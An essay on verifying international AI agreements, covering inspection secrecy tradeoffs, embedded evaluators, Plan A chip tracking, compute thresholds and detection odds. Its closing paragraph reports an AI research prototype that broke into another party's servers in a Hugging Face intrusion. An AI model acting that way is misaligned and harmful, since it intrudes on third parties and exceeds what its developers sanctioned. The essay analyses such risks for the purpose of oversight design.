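A country might refuse to admit inspectors even if inspections were free and reliable. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the access needed to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses for a rival to exploit in a war. Daley, who summarizes their argument in War on the Rocks, says the problem is worst when a country can't learn enough with its own satellites and spies and when inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on together. Large AI data centers meet both conditions.

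Their argument can be put as two conditions on the level of access. If D(a) is the chance of detecting a violation with access a, and S(a) is the harm from what else the inspectors learn, then an agreement needs some a for which

D(a) ≥ D* and S(a) ≤ S*

where D* is the least assurance one side will accept and S* the most exposure the other will tolerate. More access usually raises both D and S. If S passes its limit before D reaches its own, no amount of negotiation over the number of inspectors will produce an agreement. The parties need a different kind of access.

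Fear of exposing secrets can lead a government to resist inspections. Harack and colleagues cite research finding that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War partly because he feared they would learn how his security services worked and that foreign powers would use the information to attack his regime. The more a rival's intelligence services already know about what inspectors would see, the less an inspection gives away.

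The tradeoff is harder for some technologies than for others. Arms control is easier when outsiders can easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is separate from civilian industry, two factors examined in Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). As Daley retells it, the paper contrasts missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

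Daley places AI computing between the two. A cluster of thousands of chips is a physical installation, like a silo, but it may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs in the same week. An inspector checking whether a run stayed below a threshold could also learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites serve its armed forces.

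Daley argues that an agreement has to "separate the compliance signal from the secret", a requirement he calls filterability. The inspected country must be able to check what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they shouldn't see. The neutral data center is one attempt to meet this requirement. Another is a design by Harack and colleagues for small data centers in shipping containers, which would let a rival monitor what a military's chips are doing without learning where they are. They call the idea highly speculative.

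Daley considers it unproven that any system could achieve this separation against a determined state. He also thinks progress in analysis could make the separation harder, because methods that find more violations also extract more secrets from harmless-looking records, including records that a rival stored years earlier. A country deciding what to disclose in 2026 has to guess what an AI system in 2030 could infer from those disclosures.

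### How much doubt is acceptable?

No technical method can set D*, the assurance a government requires. The 1963 dispute between Washington and Moscow over three or seven inspections a year shows how political the choice is. In an invented example, 50 unexplained tremors occur in a year, five of them are secret nuclear tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55 percent chance. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious sites. But a seismologist who calculated both percentages would still have no basis for calling either one sufficient.

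The answer depends on how much harm an undetected test would do and how much espionage an extra inspection would allow. The two governments disagreed about both, and about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. They eventually banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect without entering each other's territory.

Later governments accepted some uncertainty. In 1988, Secretary of State George Shultz defended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles before senators, telling them there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" and arguing that the treaty's successive layers of checks were good enough.

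Harack and colleagues pose the same question to AI negotiators. Suppose a flawless system monitors 80 percent of a country's AI hardware. If the country has a million H100-equivalents, the unmonitored 20 percent could perform 10^26 operations in three to six days, depending on the number format. Whether that matters depends on the agreement's goal. It would be unacceptable to a government trying to prevent even one forbidden training run, but a government worried about its rival's overall pace might accept it, since the monitored chips would show roughly how fast the rival was moving.

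### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

American AI companies have offered more access than any treaty requires. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps, starting with placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies, followed by coordination within the industry and between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

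On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and it is not legally enforceable.

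Evaluators working inside a laboratory could observe the stages of development that outsiders see least. They could test models months before release, with safeguards off, and ask staff how they use them for research. Of the four subgoals, they would help most with checking the properties of declared models. They might also notice undeclared work, because they would talk to employees every day. Their value depends on terms the pledges don't specify, such as who pays them, which systems they may enter and what they may publish. METR, for example, had to give OpenAI a veto over some of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

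The accord's auditors would probably see less. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own controls learns about its procedures, which may be weak even if the company follows them perfectly. To learn much about capabilities, the auditor would need to test models or inspect records of chip use.

If the findings from either arrangement became public, Beijing might learn that a stronger unreleased model exists and roughly how far ahead it is. Public releases understate the American lead by about two months, and the findings would reduce that error. Beijing could not confirm that the evaluators had seen every model. Both arrangements also leave out companies that didn't volunteer, secret government projects and hidden clusters. By the weakest-link rule, they would add little to Beijing's chance of detecting a deliberate violation.

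Beijing would also have to believe the findings. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes checking a system one controls from checking a system somebody else operates. The second adds problems of trust to all the technical ones. An evaluator whom Anthropic admits on its own terms may satisfy Anthropic's board, but a foreign government has no control over the evaluator or the model. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, writes that from Beijing's perspective, an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models can't be separated from those companies' interests. Dong adds that Washington finds little reassurance in an open safety pledge that nobody outside can verify.

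The choice of official could deepen that distrust. On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). If Clayton's office also received the auditors' findings, Beijing would have reason to suspect that American intelligence was choosing which ones to release.

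Evaluators would also be a security risk to their hosts. The assessors in the neutral data center would report one bit at a time, but an embedded evaluator might learn a laboratory's methods, schedule and weak points. A rival's intelligence service could gain more by recruiting the evaluator than by reading the evaluator's published work. This risk increases with deeper access, as one would expect from Coe and Vaynman's argument.

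Harack and colleagues note that Microsoft and Huawei have let foreign governments examine their source code in tightly controlled facilities. American laboratories could similarly extend embedded evaluation by letting a foreign government choose some of the tests and confirm which model was tested, while the evaluators kept the weights and methods to themselves. The US government would presumably want the same access to Chinese laboratories, but neither the companies' pledges nor the accord provides it.

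## Which objects offer the best compromise between visibility and relevance?

An agreement has to specify something its parties can count or check. For AI, the main candidates are chips, training runs, finished models, the companies that build them and the research behind them.

### The case for each candidate

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory. MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* builds on the same idea. Governments would find existing chips through supply records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work and inspections of suspected sites. Inspectors would then determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

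Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into watching chips at declared sites, bringing every new chip into such sites, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to work even under a very low compute threshold, because inspectors can monitor each of the few firms that make the chips. If doubts remained about a declared site, inspectors could cut its power. Finding hidden chips gets harder as the threshold falls. If inspectors can't find them, the agreement covers "only the compute that actors choose to show".

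Training runs are closer than chips to what most proposals limit. Scher and Thiergart, for example, use a threshold on pretraining compute as a proxy for safety, but this leaves out post-training, which contributed heavily to GPT-5's capability. Inspectors learn about a run mainly from the records of the chips that performed it, so a rule about runs also needs a register of chips.

Finished models are the most relevant object when an agreement bans a capability. But testers see only the models that developers submit or release, and a poor score may reflect the test setup rather than a lack of capability.

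Entity-based regulation puts duties on a whole company instead of on each model or training run. A government might select companies by their spending on AI research, then require them to report on their safety practices and internal use of models. Large companies are easy to identify because they hire people, raise money and publish accounts. This approach also covers work that a rule about training runs would not, such as small research experiments.

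Better algorithms don't make entity-based rules obsolete, but the rules have gaps. A spending test could miss a newcomer such as DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and a secret military project may not belong to a company at all. Entity-based rules therefore work better in domestic law, where the state can demand answers, than in an agreement between rival states.

Research is nearly invisible unless someone publishes it. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project also known as Plan A, would require companies to disclose their training code, experiments and algorithms. Model weights and customer data would stay secret.

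METR's experience shows why evaluators might want research to be public. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each question needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI, so METR couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies could redact what they had shared, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. If research were public, outside scientists wouldn't have to know in advance which facts would matter, and they could check many rules by reading the code.

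Openness would deprive companies of much of their intellectual property and the United States of part of its lead over China. It would also help a secret project, whose developers could read everyone else's methods while publishing nothing. One of the plan's authors gave numerical estimates for three possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | AI progress that a secret project could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches governments and the public |
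|---|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly all research | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors publish redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors send only an occasional yes-or-no signal | 7% | 0% |

These are guesses, and they assume that half of AI progress comes from methods and data and half from training compute. If they are roughly right, moving from redacted reports to full publication would more than double what outsiders learn and increase the leak by more than half.

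### Where satellite detection meets the thresholds

A lower compute threshold takes a smaller cluster to break. Suppose an H100-equivalent performs 10^15 operations per second and does useful training work 40 percent of the time. The number of chips N that can complete F operations in t seconds is then

N = F ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × t)

The table applies this to the four proposed bans compared earlier, and to a run of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order.

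| Size of run (FLOP) | Who would ban anything larger | Chips to finish in 29 days | In 90 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 1,000 | 320 | 80 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10,000 | 3,200 | 790 |
| 10^26 | None of the four at this level | 100,000 | 32,000 | 7,900 |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre | 1 million | 320,000 | 79,000 |

Satellites reliably find only data centers with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 1,000 could therefore break the 10^24 ban within about a month without being reliably detected. A cluster large enough to break the 10^25 ban in one month would be at the limit of detection, and one that took three months would be below it. Only the 10^27 bans would require a cluster that satellites could reliably find even if the run lasted a year. Training on 8-bit numbers would roughly halve every chip count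 in the table.

The lower bans have to rely on chip records, informants and inspections much more than on satellites. The MIRI draft would leave 16 H100s unmonitored, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are too slow for a forbidden run. But that protects the ban only if governments know where nearly all the other chips are.

Better methods make this problem worse. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today takes about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years:

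10^25 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^24

The number of chips needed to produce the capability in a month falls from 10,000 to about 1,100. Even a capability that today takes 10^27 FLOP, or 320,000 chips for 90 days, would need fewer than 10,000 chips after a little over three years. If the number of chips needed fell tenfold a year instead, this would take about a year and a half.

Each time governments lower the threshold to keep pace, buildings become less useful to count. Governments can count chips instead for as long as dangerous training needs specialized hardware.

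### What Plan A would track

AI Futures Project recommends, but does not predict, a plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes how chips would be tracked in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing chips, and move almost all of them to licensed data centers that auditors from the other country can inspect.

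A follow-up article, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, lists the duties in more detail:

- Chip factories, chip buyers and data centers register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers need permission to resell chips.
- Data centers that train models publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they are running the code they claim to run.
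- The chips eventually carry software that lets either country stop their work.

The plan therefore tracks hardware, companies and training runs, but it limits capability. Both governments would set the same limit on what models may do and raise it together.

According to Alexander, the team estimates that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because giant data centers are hard to hide and the manufacturers' customer records could reveal the rest. The plan also estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent range) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The untraced 1.5 percent in Alexander's account is close to the pessimistic end of that range.

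Public evidence leaves a larger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for about a million of 20.2 million chips, or 5 percent. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and investigative reports that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. That is about 1.5 percent of the world's stock, and Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China is more than twice as high. Under an agreement, Beijing could declare the smuggled chips, but Washington would need a way to check that the declaration was complete.

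A small percentage can also be a large number of chips. If 1.5 percent of today's 20 million H100-equivalents stayed hidden, those 300,000 could perform 10^24 operations in a little over two hours and 10^27 in about 96 days, which is enough to break any of the four training bans in the table. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, so the same percentage would be 3 million.

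Plan A can accept a hidden stock of that size because it has a different aim, which is to keep a secret project from overtaking the declared ones. The declared projects would have about 65 times as many chips and would keep getting more. Alexander reports that, by the team's calculation, the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive military advantage.

That decade depends on slow progress in algorithms. If methods improved threefold a year, 1.5 percent of today's chips could do in under four years what all of them can do now. It would take ten years only if methods improved about 1.5-fold a year. Overtaking the declared projects would be harder than matching today's total, so this calculation doesn't refute the team's estimate. The plan does try to slow algorithmic progress by steering companies toward improving their models with more compute, but compulsory publication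 would give the secret project many of the algorithmic improvements they still make.

Tracking also works only for a limited time. Alexander writes that "trustless deals become impossible" once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware universities own, since anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks governments should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two. Phones and laptops could eventually cause a similar problem. The plan estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. If production approached twice its current level, which might happen in the mid-2030s, governments would cap it, redesign the chips so they can't train AI, or both.

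The agreement could collapse before tracking stops working. One of the plan's authors estimates a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would break down or weaken significantly within its first ten years. Another estimates about a 20 percent chance that a secret project overtakes the agreement's members or comes close enough to force them to act.

### What critics say about Plan A

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all use of compute but has no procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap because a ceiling on capability requires judgment. Two governments with the same test results and records could still disagree about whether a model was too dangerous, and better monitoring wouldn't settle that.

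Others object to the openness. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware. He proposed restricting advanced knowledge to vetted researchers and having China and the United States station officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then know the method and could run it secretly. Secrecy would keep the method from others, but not from these two governments, which are best able to cheat.

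A contributor to the project prefers a version that severely restricts the supply of chips and puts less effort into stopping algorithmic progress. He guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. This version would rely more directly on what can be observed, the chip supply, but better algorithms would still make hidden chips more useful each year.

One of the most common objections to the plan was that it amounts to global surveillance. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares its rules to those for controlled medicines, where factories and pharmacies also register and undergo inspections. It adds that American rules from January 2026 already require chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security in some cases. The comparison with medicines is fair for a few chip factories and large data centers, but it would be weaker if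 governments had to control the production of consumer electronics. The plan would also ban training new open-weight models after 2030, which the article concedes is a real loss of freedom.

### The best choice changes with the aim

A simple score shows how the choice depends on what an agreement limits. Let O be an object's visibility and R its relevance, each on a scale from 0 to 10. If w is the weight on visibility, then

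score = O^w × R^(1 − w)

Because the terms multiply, an object that scores zero for visibility or relevance scores zero overall. This is appropriate if an object that nobody can see, or that reveals nothing, is useless. The table uses w = 0.5, which weights visibility and relevance equally. All the scores are judgments, and the visibility scores assume that inspectors can visit declared sites and test the models that developers submit, but can't search a laboratory for other models.

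| Object | Visibility | Relevance to a cap on training size | Score for the cap | Relevance to a ban on biological capability | Score for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips tracked from the factory | 8 | 5 | 6.3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Declared training runs | 5 | 10 | 7.1 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Evaluated models | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 9 | 5.2 |

Training runs are the best compromise for the cap, because they are what it limits. Evaluated models are the best compromise for the biological ban, although they are the hardest of the three objects to observe.

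A government that expected its rival to cheat might care more about visibility. Once w rises above about 0.6, chips replace training runs as the best object for the cap. At 0.7, chips score 6.9 and runs 6.2. For the biological ban, the three objects then all score between 4.2 and 4.3, so none is a good choice by itself.

### Using a visible object to find a relevant one

An agreement can combine objects instead of choosing one. Inspectors would use a chip register to find the right sites and records at those sites to identify the large training runs, and evaluators would then test the resulting models. Each step narrows the search, so the most intrusive checks apply to the fewest cases. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, few enough for evaluators to test individually.

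The drawback is that a violation has to be caught at every step. If the steps are independent, the chance of detecting it is

P = p(chips) × p(records) × p(test)

Suppose officials are aware of 95 percent of the relevant chips, records reveal 90 percent of forbidden runs on those chips, and tests identify 80 percent of dangerous models. The chance of detecting a dangerous model is then about 68 percent. A perfect test would raise it to about 86 percent. If the run uses a hidden cluster, the chance is zero, and better records and tests at declared sites make no difference.

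Some violations may happen on hardware that the rules allow and never trigger the first step. The MIRI draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, but 16 unmonitored H100s could reach that limit in about six months at 40 percent utilization. Distillation can also avoid triggering the first step. A system that tested only models above the European Union's threshold would have missed Kimi K2.5.

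Random inspections would do little to close the gap. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts. If inspectors visited 300 of them at random each year, a hidden site would have a 1 to 3 percent chance of being visited, even if it were on their list. Informants are more promising, except for detecting very small projects. Governments could also test every released model regardless of how much compute it used, which would cover public models trained with little compute but not private ones.

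OpenAI kept the research prototype behind the Hugging Face intrusion private, and outsiders noticed it only after it had broken into someone else's servers. OpenAI was a known company, but a chip register would have shown only normal hardware use for an AI laboratory. An entity-based rule could have required OpenAI to submit its strongest internal models for testing, but inspectors would still have depended on the company to tell them the prototype existed.
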